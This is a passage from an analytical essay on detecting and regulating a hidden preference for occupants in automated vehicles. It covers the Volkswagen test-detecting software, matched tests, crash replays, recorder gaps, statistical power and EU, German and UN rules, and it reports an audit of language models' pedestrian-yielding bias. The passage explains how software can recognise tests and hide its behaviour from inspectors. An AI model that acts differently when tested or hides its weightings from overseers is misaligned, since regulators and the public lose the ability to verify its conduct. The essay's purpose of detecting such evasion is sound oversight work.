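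Liu starts with a case that some readers might accept, in which only a few people of great value to society, such as Nobel laureates, have the device. But other people would want one, and full immunity would be useless if everybody had it. Manufacturers would therefore have to rank the owners, and a car would spare whoever had the highest status. The car would usually end up hitting the person of lowest status, so designers might simplify the software by having it aim at that person from the start.

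A government could use the ranks to reward good citizens or punish offenders. Liu thinks a commercial market is more likely, with companies offering higher ranks through loyalty schemes or insurance. Protection would then depend on having a higher rank than the people nearby, so customers would have to keep outbidding one another, and the total danger would stay the same. Danaher contrasts this with health insurance, where a rich person can buy better cover without making anyone else sicker. Someone who buys immunity pays for the car to hit another person instead. Danaher also stresses that Liu is not recommending the device.

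Some protection of this kind would harm nobody. A cyclist's phone could transmit her position so that cars detected her earlier and braked in time, which would be closer to a bicycle lamp than to an immunity device. But once cars received the signal, a company could also give paying subscribers more weight in the cost function while still advertising the service as a detection aid. The app would look the same to subscribers either way, and the people endangered by the extra weighting might never have heard of the service.

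A manufacturer could favour the better off without a device. Lim and Taeihagh point out that, under US liability law, damages for a death can depend on the income the victim's dependents lose, so a manufacturer could limit its costs by making its cars drive more cautiously in affluent districts. It could then say it was adapting to local conditions, as careful drivers do.

### The Volkswagen precedent

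These disguises are hypothetical, but a carmaker has hidden its software's behaviour before. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, described Volkswagen's method in *What does the VW Scandal mean for Robocars?*, published by Brad Ideas and reprinted by Robohub in October 2015. In official US emissions tests, cars followed a set driving pattern on rollers in a garage. Volkswagen designed the software in its diesel cars to recognise the test and keep emissions below the legal limit. In ordinary driving, the software switched to settings that improved performance and mileage but in some modes reportedly produced 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as California allowed.

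The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, and West Virginia University exposed the deception by measuring the cars' emissions on the road instead of in a laboratory. John German, one of the researchers, had expected diesel cars in the United States to be relatively clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Instead, the group found that Volkswagens exceeded the US standard by up to 35 times. Further investigation uncovered the software, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days. Fines and lawsuits followed, and in 2017 a US court sentenced a former executive, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison. Investigators also found test-detecting software in other makers' cars.

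The Volkswagen case shows that a large manufacturer can keep illegal software secret for years, although several people must have known about it. It also weakens the idea that official certification is enough, since Volkswagen, as Templeton points out, cheated in a government certification process. He doubted that a rogue engineer could have acted alone. He later cited reports that Volkswagen had relied heavily on a new engine, and that its engineers could not deliver what the company had promised. If those reports are right, the fraud began as a way to conceal a failure. A company that had promised regulators an impartial car, and then found it could not build one in time, might feel similar pressure.

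Templeton was less worried about cheating on safety. He predicted that makers of automated cars would insure their own fleets and therefore have "zero interest" in making them unsafe, because they would pay for every accident. This is a good argument against selling a car that crashes too often, but it doesn't rule out an occupant preference, because a company that pays for all the harm still gains by shifting it onto whoever's injuries cost it less. Templeton also thought companies were far more likely to cheat in ways that benefited customers and increased sales, such as letting cars break traffic laws to arrive sooner. An occupant preference would benefit customers too, but they would be less likely to notice it, because they couldn't feel a slightly lower chance of dying the way Volkswagen's buyers could feel the engine's performance on every drive.

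Outsiders can also gather evidence more easily about diesel emissions than about crash choices. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides whenever its engine runs, so researchers could expose a 35-fold excess by testing a few cars on the road. They can observe how an automated car chooses in an unavoidable crash only when one happens, and such crashes are probably too rare to wait for.

Volkswagen had to make its software recognise the test because the test measured what the company wanted to hide. A manufacturer with an occupant preference might not need a special test mode. If the official tests never made the car choose between its occupant and a cyclist, the manufacturer could use the same software in tests and on the road and still pass. Investigators would then find no code for detecting tests, only a number or a trained network that the company could explain in some other way.

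Lane position and passing distance are more like emissions, since anyone with a suitable camera can record them on any trip. But the investigators who tested Volkswagen's cars could compare their readings with a legal limit. Someone who found that one company's cars passed cyclists ten centimetres closer than a rival's would still have to show that this was too close, that it protected the occupants, and that the company knew.

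## How a hidden preference could be detected

To prove that a car has a hidden preference for its occupants, investigators would have to show that it favours them and that the manufacturer knows this. Matched tests, replays of recorded events and crash statistics can provide evidence of how the car behaves. Evidence of what the manufacturer knows will usually be in its files. The manufacturer also controls the software and most of the recordings, so outsiders often have only crash statistics and what they observe on the road.

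### Matched tests

A matched test gives the driving software two situations that differ in a single fact. If the software responds differently, that fact must be the cause. The tester doesn't have to read the code, but needs a working copy of the software in a simulator, because nobody can stage thousands of nearly fatal encounters on a test track.

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to general-purpose AI models, which some developers want to use for driving decisions. The audit, released in September, looked for a bias already known in human drivers. In one US study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross.

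The researchers started with 23,812 street images from three public datasets, each with one labelled pedestrian. For their "All Else Being Equal" test, they selected images in which someone close to the car was about to cross. An AI model described each scene, and the researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender and discarded descriptions that revealed that the car needed to stop. That left 3,157 scenes. They then made many versions of each scene by adding a characteristic of the pedestrian, such as age, religion or disability, and had four language models decide whether the car should stop.

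Qwen-3, a small open model, varied most between groups. It stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text didn't mention gender, but for 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men. GPT-4o, a much larger model, stopped for nearly everyone, although its rates differed by about half a percentage point between some religions. With thousands of scenes per group, even a gap that small can be statistically significant. The result for paralysed pedestrians is hard to interpret because a text in which a paralysed person starts to cross the road is nearly contradictory, and the models may have been reacting to that.

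Images are harder to match, since two photographs rarely differ only in who is crossing. For models that process images, Yoldas and colleagues devised a "self-consistency" test based on each model's own judgments. They kept only the images in which the model judged that the pedestrian meant to cross and could do so safely only if the car stopped. They then asked the model, in separate prompts, to decide whether the car should stop and to guess the pedestrian's characteristics. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it took to be fair-skinned and for none it took to be dark-skinned. LLaVA-NeXT stopped for half of the people it took to be Indian and for less than 4% of most other groups. GPT-4o refused to guess personal characteristics, so the researchers left it out.

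The self-consistency test is weaker evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because the scenes still differ and the models may guess people's characteristics wrongly. The stopping rates also cast doubt on the models' competence. LLaVA-NeXT's median rate was 1%, in scenes where it had already judged that the car needed to stop. Yoldas and colleagues call this "driver-privileging", but it could also mean the model's answers were unreliable.

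The audit tested whether the models favoured some pedestrians over others by comparing how often they stopped for each. It did not test for bias towards occupants, because the models never had to choose between a pedestrian's safety and an occupant's. They also worked from text and still images and did not control a car. The researchers suggest extending their tests to crash dilemmas.

### Recovering the occupant weight

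A matched test for occupant preference can keep the people the same and vary their level of danger. Suppose a car can brake straight ahead and endanger a pedestrian, or swerve, which removes the danger to her but adds 0.02 to the occupant's risk. An impartial car swerves once the pedestrian's risk exceeds 0.02. A car with an occupant weight of 3 counts the occupant's extra risk as 0.06, so it swerves only when her risk exceeds 0.06.

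The tester can start with a low risk to the pedestrian and raise it in steps, for example by having her walk out a little later each time. If the car brakes straight ahead at a risk of 0.05 and swerves at 0.07, its occupant weight is between 2.5 and 3.5. Smaller steps narrow this range. If the software behaves differently from run to run, the tester can repeat each step and find the risk at which the car swerves half the time.

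A single measurement can be misleading, though. Some engineers want cars to stay in their lane unless there is a strong reason to leave it. Suppose they add a fixed penalty of 0.04 for leaving the lane, whoever is in danger. An otherwise impartial car would then also wait until the pedestrian's risk exceeded 0.06. To distinguish this car from one that favours its occupant, the tester has to change the occupant's risk as well. The car swerves when the pedestrian's risk exceeds

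r = w · g + k

where w is the occupant weight, g is the risk that swerving adds for the occupant, and k is the fixed penalty. The table gives the pedestrian's risk above which each car would swerve.

| Risk added for the occupant | Impartial car | Occupant weight of 3 | Impartial car with a lane penalty of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

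The occupant weight is the rate at which the threshold rises with the occupant's risk. Between the first two rows, the threshold of the car that favours its occupant rises by 0.06 while the occupant's risk rises by 0.02, which gives a weight of 3. With the lane penalty, both rise by 0.02, so the weight is 1.

This calculation uses the tester's risk figures, but the car acts on its own estimates. If the car underestimates the pedestrian's risk by half, it will seem to have an occupant weight of 2 even if its cost function is impartial. It may also fail to detect the pedestrian. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. The proportion of people the detectors missed was on average 20.14% higher for children than for adults, while the gap between men and women was only 1.19%. But at night the detectors missed women more often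 than men. A car that swerves less readily for a child may therefore have failed to detect the child.

To find the cause of an apparent preference, the tester can run each scene twice, once with simulated sensor data and once with a perfect list of everyone's positions. If the preference disappears in the second run, the cause is perception. The remedy depends on the cause, even though the pedestrian is in the same danger.

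Official tests rarely force a choice like this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a clearly visible pedestrian who crosses at walking pace. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. A car with an occupant weight of 10 could pass both tests, because braking for the pedestrian hardly endangers a belted occupant.

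The European rules come closest to weighing occupants against outsiders when they deal with shuttles carrying standing passengers, who may fall if the vehicle brakes hard. When another vehicle cuts in, the rules assume that the shuttle brakes at no more than 2.4 metres per second squared. When a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the figure is 6, the same as for a vehicle whose passengers are all belted in. A tester could run the same encounter with a car and then with a cyclist. If the shuttle braked just as gently for the cyclist, it would be favouring its passengers more than the rules allow.

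Matched tests can also fail because the software recognises that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's did. Testers can make this harder by reconstructing ordinary trips from real recordings and keeping the test scenes secret. They also have to check that they have received the same software the fleet uses, and test it again after each major update.

### Inspecting code and records

An inspector with full access can see the code, the trained networks, the training objectives and the design records. In a planner with an explicit cost function, the inspector can look for any number that multiplies the risk to the car's own occupants, set it to 1 and see which choices change. The inspector also has to check the planner's harm estimates for bias by comparing them with real injury records for each group.

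The list of inputs can also help inspectors detect a hidden preference. The European Commission requires manufacturers to list every variable that the system senses and describe how it affects the car's behaviour. The list might include a sensor that detects whether the seats are occupied. Such a sensor has a legitimate use, because an empty car can hit a barrier without injuring anyone inside. An inspector could run the same scenes with the car empty and occupied, and measure how much extra risk the software imposes on people outside when somebody is on board. Impartial software would impose some extra risk on them, but no more than it spared the occupant.

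In a learned system, the nearest equivalent to a weight may be in the training objective. If training deducts 100 points for a serious injury to an occupant and 40 for the same injury to a cyclist, the objective has an occupant weight of 2.5. The trained network may not follow the objective exactly, as Li and Okhrin's results showed. An inspector would also need to know which driving examples the company chose and whether passenger ratings decided which version it released.

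Design records are the best evidence that a preference was hidden rather than unintended. If an update moved cars ten centimetres closer to cyclists, the code would show the new lane position and road measurements would confirm it. But only something like a pre-release simulation report, with separate injury figures for cyclists and occupants, could show that the company knew the update endangered cyclists.

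Inspection fails if the company never measured harm to occupants and outsiders separately, because it has no report of those figures to hand over. Inspectors also have limited time. European authorities may examine some confidential material at the manufacturer's premises, but they rely on spot checks. The United Nations' new rules on automated driving depend even more on documents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), which reproduces reports of the UN meetings, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If it covers only total risk, an inspector could check every page and find no sign that the vehicle favours its occupants.

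### Replaying an event with the people exchanged

In a replay, investigators load a recorded road scene into a simulator, run the software version that was driving, and see what it would have done if the dangers to the occupant and the outsider had been swapped. They can use near misses instead of waiting for a crash, because near misses are far more common and the planner makes the same kind of comparison in them.

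This example uses the earlier three-trajectory case without the cyclist. Braking straight ahead gives the occupant a risk of 0 and the pedestrian 0.40. Swerving to the barrier gives the occupant 0.18 and the pedestrian 0.10. Exchanging their risks gives the occupant 0.40 and the pedestrian 0 if the car brakes, and the occupant 0.10 and the pedestrian 0.18 if it swerves. The table shows each car's choice, with the cost of the chosen trajectory first.

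| Car | As it happened | With the risks exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Swerves (0.28 against 0.40) | Swerves (0.28 against 0.40) |
| Occupant weight of 3 | Brakes straight (0.40 against 0.64) | Swerves (0.48 against 1.20) |
| Impartial, with a lane penalty of 0.20 | Brakes straight (0.40 against 0.48) | Brakes straight (0.40 against 0.48) |

The second car brakes straight ahead when doing so would harm the pedestrian, but swerves when braking straight ahead would harm its own occupant. The third car treats both people alike, even though it made the same choice as the second in the real event.

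One replay can miss a moderate preference. A car with an occupant weight of 1.5 would swerve in both versions of this event, so investigators need many events, including some in which the two options are almost equally good. The exchange is also easy only if the planner calculates a separate risk for each person, which an end-to-end network may not do. When the event involves two similar cars, investigators could instead let the same software drive the other car and see whether it makes the choice it had predicted for the other driver.

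A replay becomes less reliable the longer it runs. Once the simulated car does something the real car didn't, the recorded pedestrian still walks as she did in reality, although a real person might have stopped or jumped back. The software's first response is therefore better evidence than the outcome of the simulated crash.

### What the recorders keep

A replay is only as good as the recording. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, a fully automated vehicle must record:

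- when the ADS is switched on or off;
- requests to and from a remote operator;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- any collision the system detects, and any trigger of the separate crash recorder;
- when the car begins an emergency stop procedure and when it has reached a safe standstill;
- failures of the ADS or the vehicle;
- lane changes and deliberate lane crossings, though most of these need to be kept only if they happen within 30 seconds before an emergency or a collision.

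For each event it records, the car stores the type, the reason "as appropriate", the date, the time, the position and the software version. The time only has to be accurate to within one second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in a second, and its planner may choose a trajectory ten or more times.

The required data don't include the rejected trajectories, the scores the planner gave them or the risks it estimated for each person. A manufacturer could put some of this in the reason field, but the list doesn't require this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which mainly added rules for automated parking, left the list unchanged. An investigator could therefore learn from the recorder that a car crossed into the next lane two seconds before hitting a cyclist, but not whether it had a safer alternative.

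Recording the trajectories would take little space. If a planner compares 500 trajectories ten times a second, and the recorder keeps ten four-byte numbers for each, including the risk to every person nearby, fourteen seconds of driving would take up about 3 megabytes. Companies have a stronger objection, that these numbers could reveal how their software works, but they could keep them encrypted until official investigators needed them.

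The separate crash recorder, known as an event data recorder and covered by UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), may also miss a collision with a vulnerable road user. Such recorders typically start saving data when an impact changes the car's velocity by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag fires. In the earlier example, hitting a standing pedestrian at 50 km/h changed the car's velocity by only about 2 km/h, so such an impact could kill the pedestrian without triggering the recorder. The ADS must also record collisions, but only those it detects.

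ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), from a group at the UN's telecommunications agency, explores this gap through the "Molly problem". Molly, a young girl, is crossing a road alone when an automated car with nobody inside hits her, and there are no witnesses. In a survey, the great majority of people believed that such a car would stop, call the police and record the accident. The report points out that automated cars could not fully do these things and that the law might not require them to. It warns that if manufacturers choose the equipment themselves, they might neglect the interests of pedestrians and cyclists.

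Gaps like this would also distort any study of occupant preference. If recorders capture nearly every crash that injures an occupant but miss some that injure pedestrians, the cars will look fairer than they are. Investigators can correct for this by checking police and hospital records, which should include injured pedestrians even when the car stored nothing.

New rules may improve the recordings. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of one of them, a draft Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's working group on recorders agreed to require camera images from seven seconds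 before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* also describes recording the vehicle's movements and sensor information around a collision.

If the recording contains everything the planner received, and the manufacturer has kept the exact software version, investigators can recalculate the rejected trajectories even if the car didn't store them. Camera images alone may not be enough, because many cars also use radar, laser scanners and information retained from earlier moments. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, says the data should help regulators answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS [automated driving system] respond?" To detect a preference for occupants, regulators would also need to know what else the car could have done.

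### How many injuries the statistics need

Crash statistics require the least access, because regulators and companies already publish some of them. Suppose that an impartial fleet would cause half of its serious injuries outside its own cars, and investigators want to know whether a particular fleet has a higher share. The number of injuries they need is approximately

n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

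Here p₀ is the expected share and p₁ is the true share. The 1.96 limits the chance of accusing an impartial fleet to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the investigators an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They need about 194 serious injuries if the true share is 60%, and about 4,900 if it is 52%.

Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. This figure includes minor injuries, so it doesn't show how many people were seriously hurt. For illustration, suppose that human drivers would have had one serious injury every 5 million miles, and that Waymo reduced these by 82% as well. Its cars would then have had about ten serious injuries instead of 54. At least nine of those ten would have to be outside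 the cars for the same test to reject an equal split. At that rate, it would take about 5.4 billion miles, 20 times the distance covered so far, to record 194 serious injuries, and about 136 billion miles to record 4,900. Safer cars would take even longer to test because they would have fewer injuries per mile.

Many of these crashes would also provide no evidence about the crash rule, because the software has no choice to make when, for example, a speeding SUV hits a Waymo at a red light. If the cars had a choice in only a tenth of the injuries, and a preference for occupants raised outsiders' share of those injuries from 50% to 60%, outsiders' share of all injuries would rise only from 50% to 51%. Detecting that increase would take about 19,600 injuries.

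The expected share is uncertain. Driverless taxis travel empty between rides, when they can injure only outsiders. Suppose an impartial fleet injures equal numbers of occupants and outsiders when carrying passengers, but two-fifths of its miles are empty and just as dangerous to outsiders. Outsiders would then make up 62.5% of the injured, more than the 60% the investigators were looking for. The investigators could avoid this error by counting only trips with passengers, but they would still have to account for seat belts, vehicle weight and how many pedestrians use the roads.

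A hidden preference can be easier to detect in the injuries of one group of road users than in those of another. In Geisslinger's simulations, road users outside the vehicle suffered about 37.7% of the total harm under the ethical planner and 42.3% under the selfish one. If these were shares of real injuries, telling the two planners apart would take about 880 injuries. The share suffered by vulnerable road users differed much more, at 10% under the ethical planner and 22% under the selfish one, so about 60 injuries would be enough. A weaker preference than the selfish planner's would be harder to detect.

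Everyday driving provides far more data than crashes do. Suppose that passing distances normally vary with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. A researcher with a roadside camera could then detect the update that moved cars ten centimetres towards cyclists by measuring about 63 passes before it and 63 after it. To find out whether the update protected occupants, the researcher would also need access to the software or a model of how passing distance affects the risks to occupants and cyclists.

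A large fall in crash injuries does not show whether a fleet favours its occupants either. Suppose human drivers on certain roads would cause 100 serious injuries, 50 to people in their own cars and 50 to people outside. Two automated fleets each reduce the total by 82%, to 18. In the first fleet, nine of the injured are occupants and nine are outsiders. In the second, three are occupants and 15 are outsiders. Both companies can truthfully advertise the same improvement, and even outsiders are much safer with the second fleet than with human drivers. Official targets can also omit this distinction. The European Commission's 2022 rules give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, without separating deaths inside the vehicle from deaths outside it.

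To find out whether either fleet favours its occupants, investigators would have to compare it with the same cars running at an occupant weight of 1. The split of injuries isn't enough, because belts and airbags might explain the second fleet's unequal split, and the first fleet could favour its occupants despite its equal split if an impartial version of the same cars would have injured, say, seven occupants and only eight outsiders. Only the manufacturer, or someone with a working copy of its software, can make the comparison.

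## What laws and guidelines prohibit

The most direct legal ban on favouring occupants is in the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. The regulation sets the conditions for type approval, an authority's certification that a vehicle design meets the legal requirements before anyone may sell it. Three points in its Annex II concern whom the vehicle protects:

- Point 2.1.1.1: faced with an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the ADS must not weight people by their personal characteristics.
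- Point 2.1.1.2: the protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of human life inside it.
- Point 2.1.2: the strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take into account how vulnerable the road users involved are.

The first two points are mandatory, while the third uses the weaker "should". The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 without changing Annex II, so all three still apply as first adopted.

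The EU rules apply to few vehicles so far. The regulation covers driverless taxis and other vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that drive a predefined route between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. A private car that drives itself on the motorway and then hands control back to its owner comes under a separate UN regulation on lane keeping. Since 2022 manufacturers have brought driverless vehicles to the EU market through a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The 2026 amendment began to lift that limit, but only for automated parking at up to 30 km/h, where a choice between lives will be very rare.

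### What "subordinated" demands

The regulation doesn't define "subordinated". A manufacturer's lawyer could argue for the ordinary meaning, "placed lower in rank". On that reading, the regulation bans only cars that put their occupants first however great the danger to others, as the selfish planner did in the Munich tests. A car with an occupant weight of 3 would be legal, because a large danger to a pedestrian could still outweigh a small danger to the occupant. The lawyer could add that the previous point bans "any weighting", and that the drafters could have repeated those words if they had wanted to ban every occupant weight above 1.

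This argument is too permissive, because it would also allow an occupant weight of a million. Even at that weight, a pedestrian's certain death would outweigh a one in ten million risk to the occupant. Any limit between 3 and a million would be arbitrary, whereas any weight above 1 counts an outsider's life for less than an occupant's. Annex II also requires the ADS to give the highest priority to protecting human life, and that requirement does not distinguish between people inside and outside the vehicle. Until a court rules, the best reading is that any occupant weight above 1 breaks the rule.

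Giving occupants a weight below 1 does not break the regulation, because it bans only favouring them over people outside. Point 2.1.1.1 does not bar favouring outsiders either, because being inside the vehicle is not a personal characteristic. If it were, the drafters would not have needed point 2.1.1.2. The manufacturer must still show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risks to its occupants, which limits how readily it can sacrifice them. Within that limit, a driverless shuttle could offer the altruistic and impartial modes of the "ethical knob", but not the egoistic one, even if the manufacturer disclosed it.

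A planner can account for vulnerability while weighting everyone equally. A collision at 50 km/h harms a cyclist more than a belted occupant, and the Munich planner includes this difference in its harm estimates without changing the weights. Age is harder to include because, although an elderly cyclist is more vulnerable than a young one, age is also a personal characteristic. If a car raised its harm estimate for a cyclist because she is old, her age would change whom the car hits, which point 2.1.1.1 seems meant to prevent. This would be so even if the designer meant only to predict her injuries, not to value her life differently. The safer course is to base vulnerability on how someone is travelling and leave age out.

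Both bans protect "human life", so they may not cover injuries. Suppose one trajectory gives the occupant a 10% chance of a broken leg, another gives a cyclist a 30% chance of one, and neither could kill anybody. A car that chose the second would have an occupant weight above 3, but it would not have ranked one life below another. An authority could still object under point 2.1.1, which requires the ADS to minimise risks to the safety of occupants and other road users. The gap hardly matters in fast traffic, where most crashes that can break a leg can also kill, but it matters more for slow urban shuttles.

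The regulation also doesn't settle whether the number of people at risk matters. If a shuttle can save its five occupants only by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian, an impartial least-harm rule would have it do so. The rule gives the pedestrian's life the same weight as each occupant's, so it is hard to say that the pedestrian's life is subordinated to theirs. Coca-Vila would still condemn the manoeuvre, because the pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger.

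Rules that don't compare outcomes can also protect occupants without ranking them higher. In the three-trajectory example, Gerdes's rule would have the car brake straight ahead, which protects the occupant but endangers the pedestrian. The rule would still have the car do this if their positions were reversed, so it probably complies. The European Commission mentions braking as an acceptable strategy. Once the ADS can no longer avoid a pedestrian who crosses unusually fast, it may switch from avoiding the collision to making it less severe, but only if the manufacturer can show that this increases the safety of "the vehicle occupants and the other road users".

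The "and" could mean that both groups must become safer or that their combined risk must fall. Suppose that continuing to swerve gives the occupant a risk of 0.05 and the pedestrian 0.30, while braking gives them 0.01 and 0.32. Braking lowers the total from 0.35 to 0.33 but leaves the pedestrian worse off. If both groups must become safer, the car may not switch to braking. That would protect this pedestrian, but it would also forbid a switch that raised the occupant's risk to 0.06 and cut the pedestrian's to 0.05. It makes more sense to count everyone's safety together, with the ban on subordination preventing a manufacturer from counting occupants more heavily.

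### Whether the rule covers ordinary driving

All three points come under the heading of emergency operation, which the regulation defines as a response to events "requiring prompt action" to limit harm. Point 2.1.1.1 applies only when someone's life is unavoidably at risk. Point 2.1.1.2 has no such condition, so it should also cover an emergency in which the car can still avoid a crash. But it is part of a provision about detecting collisions and braking or steering to avoid them, and it doesn't naturally extend to where a car drives in its lane on an uneventful trip.

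The update described earlier moved a fleet ten centimetres towards cyclists, which saved some occupants but killed a larger number of cyclists. No single pass of a cyclist calls for prompt action, so different provisions apply. These require the ADS to keep "appropriate distances", give human life the highest priority and minimise risk when a critical situation could become imminent, for example with a cyclist. An authority could invoke them against the update because it raises total deaths from 24 to 27.6 a year.

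The company would have a good argument that the risk is not unreasonable. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall level of risk to occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. If human drivers would have killed 50 people on the same roads, the fleet is much safer both before and after the update. The company has to make this comparison for each safety-relevant scenario, so it can't use a good record on other roads to hide a bad one with cyclists. But within the scenario of passing a cyclist, it may still be able to combine the risks to occupants and other road users.

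A court could read the ban as covering all driving, because a company might otherwise move its preference from the emergency software to lane position and following distance. This reading would suit the rule's purpose, but courts are often reluctant to interpret a technical requirement broadly when a company faces fines for breaking it. The Commission could remove the doubt by moving point 2.1.1.2 to the general requirements for all driving.

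### How approval authorities check

A manufacturer seeking approval prepares three sets of documents. The first is a short information document that describes the automated driving system and includes a declaration that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to occupants or other road users. The second is a fuller package that explains the system's functions and control strategies, which the authority keeps available for at least ten years after the vehicle goes out of production. The third is confidential analysis, which the manufacturer keeps but must show to inspectors.

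That analysis must cover how the ADS makes decisions, including decisions about emergency manoeuvres. If the planner has an explicit cost function, inspectors could ask to see it in the analysis. If the system keeps learning, the manufacturer must also document how the system processes data. But these requirements don't oblige a company to calculate its occupant weight, and inspectors make only spot checks. They check whether the safety argument is understandable and logical, whether the company has built what it describes, and whether its testing plans are adequate.

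Authorities may test any requirement in Annex II themselves. They can simulate situations that are hard to stage on a track, once the manufacturer has shown that the simulator is reliable. An authority could therefore run matched tests to measure how a car weighs its occupants' safety against a cyclist's, but it has no procedure for doing so. The prescribed scenarios cover situations such as lane changes, junctions and braking for pedestrians, and the official testing guidance from 2025 doesn't cover points 2.1.1.1 and 2.1.1.2.

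An authority that wrote its own test would have to decide how much error to allow. Suppose its estimates of the occupant's risk and the pedestrian's risk could each be wrong by 20%. An impartial car might then appear to have an occupant weight between about 0.67 (0.8 divided by 1.2) and 1.5 (1.2 divided by 0.8). The authority would reject honest manufacturers if it insisted on exactly 1, but accepting anything up to 1.5 would let through some cars with a deliberate weight of 1.4.

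Software updates are another weak point. The manufacturer must change the approved software's identification number when an update alters a function that the regulation covers. In practice the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update does this. It might decide that a ten-centimetre change in lane position doesn't require a new number, and the authority might never hear of it. The regulation also requires regular independent audits of the manufacturer's safety processes, for example every two years, but these are internal. Even after approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the ADS throughout its lifetime.

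### German and European origins

The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics closely resembles a German rule. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry and led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission held that nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. In unavoidable accidents, its rules would forbid distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and offsetting victims against one another. However, the commission thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

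The commission added that people involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This is stricter than the later EU rule in that it would keep the shuttle with five people on board off the pavement, where a pedestrian is clearly uninvolved. But it is also narrower, because it may not protect a driver in an oncoming car from a car that favours its occupants. She helps to create the risks of traffic just as the shuttle's occupants do.

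These rules were only recommendations, but the German parliament made part of them binding when it amended the Road Traffic Act in 2021. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option would cause harm, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger someone, it must not weight people by personal characteristics. The Act leaves out the commission's sentence about uninvolved people and has no separate rule on occupants and people outside the vehicle.

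In 2020 a group of experts advising the European Commission, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, thought that regulators might be unable to specify exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. The group argued that the car's behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from a fair distribution of risk in all its driving. It suggested that cars might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. It also wanted no category of road user to be in more danger from automated cars than from an equivalent amount of human driving.

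That last test is useful but weak. In the earlier example, the second fleet injured three occupants and 15 outsiders. It passes the test even if it systematically favours its occupants, because both occupants and outsiders were far safer than with human drivers. The group's broader idea of fair risk would rule out such a fleet, and it covers the lane-position case that the EU regulation may miss, but it is not binding.

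The EU's own rule appeared late. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), a working draft from July 2021, required the ADS to adapt to safety risks, for example "by giving all road users and vehicle occupants the highest priority". This gives no guidance when their interests conflict, because the two groups cannot both come first. The draft's driving requirements did not include the ban on subordination or the one on personal characteristics.

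The draft included a rule that the vehicle must avoid a crash if it could do so safely without causing another. In the margin, German officials asked what "safely" meant. Navya, a French maker of driverless shuttles, described a shuttle that can't avoid a pedestrian without risking being hit from behind, although the pedestrian would suffer the worse injuries. Under the draft, the shuttle could arguably have hit the pedestrian to avoid causing a second crash. The final regulation omits that rule. By August 2022 the drafters had replaced "all road users and vehicle occupants" with "human life" and added the two bans. The shuttle in Navya's example would now break the law if it killed the pedestrian to protect its passengers from a jolt.

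### Rules outside the EU

The global rules that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first of the two instruments, Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Under the notice from the United Nations (2026), it will bind the countries in the relevant treaty except those that object or opt out. The second is a global technical regulation under a different treaty, which includes the United States, and it has no effect in a country until that country adopts it.

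*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes two requirements from the draft technical regulation. The driving behaviour of the automated driving system "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Neither requirement specifies whose injuries matter. If a car made a crash less severe for its occupants by making it worse for a cyclist, the manufacturer could claim that the car had reduced the severity, and an inspector would need some further principle to reject the claim.

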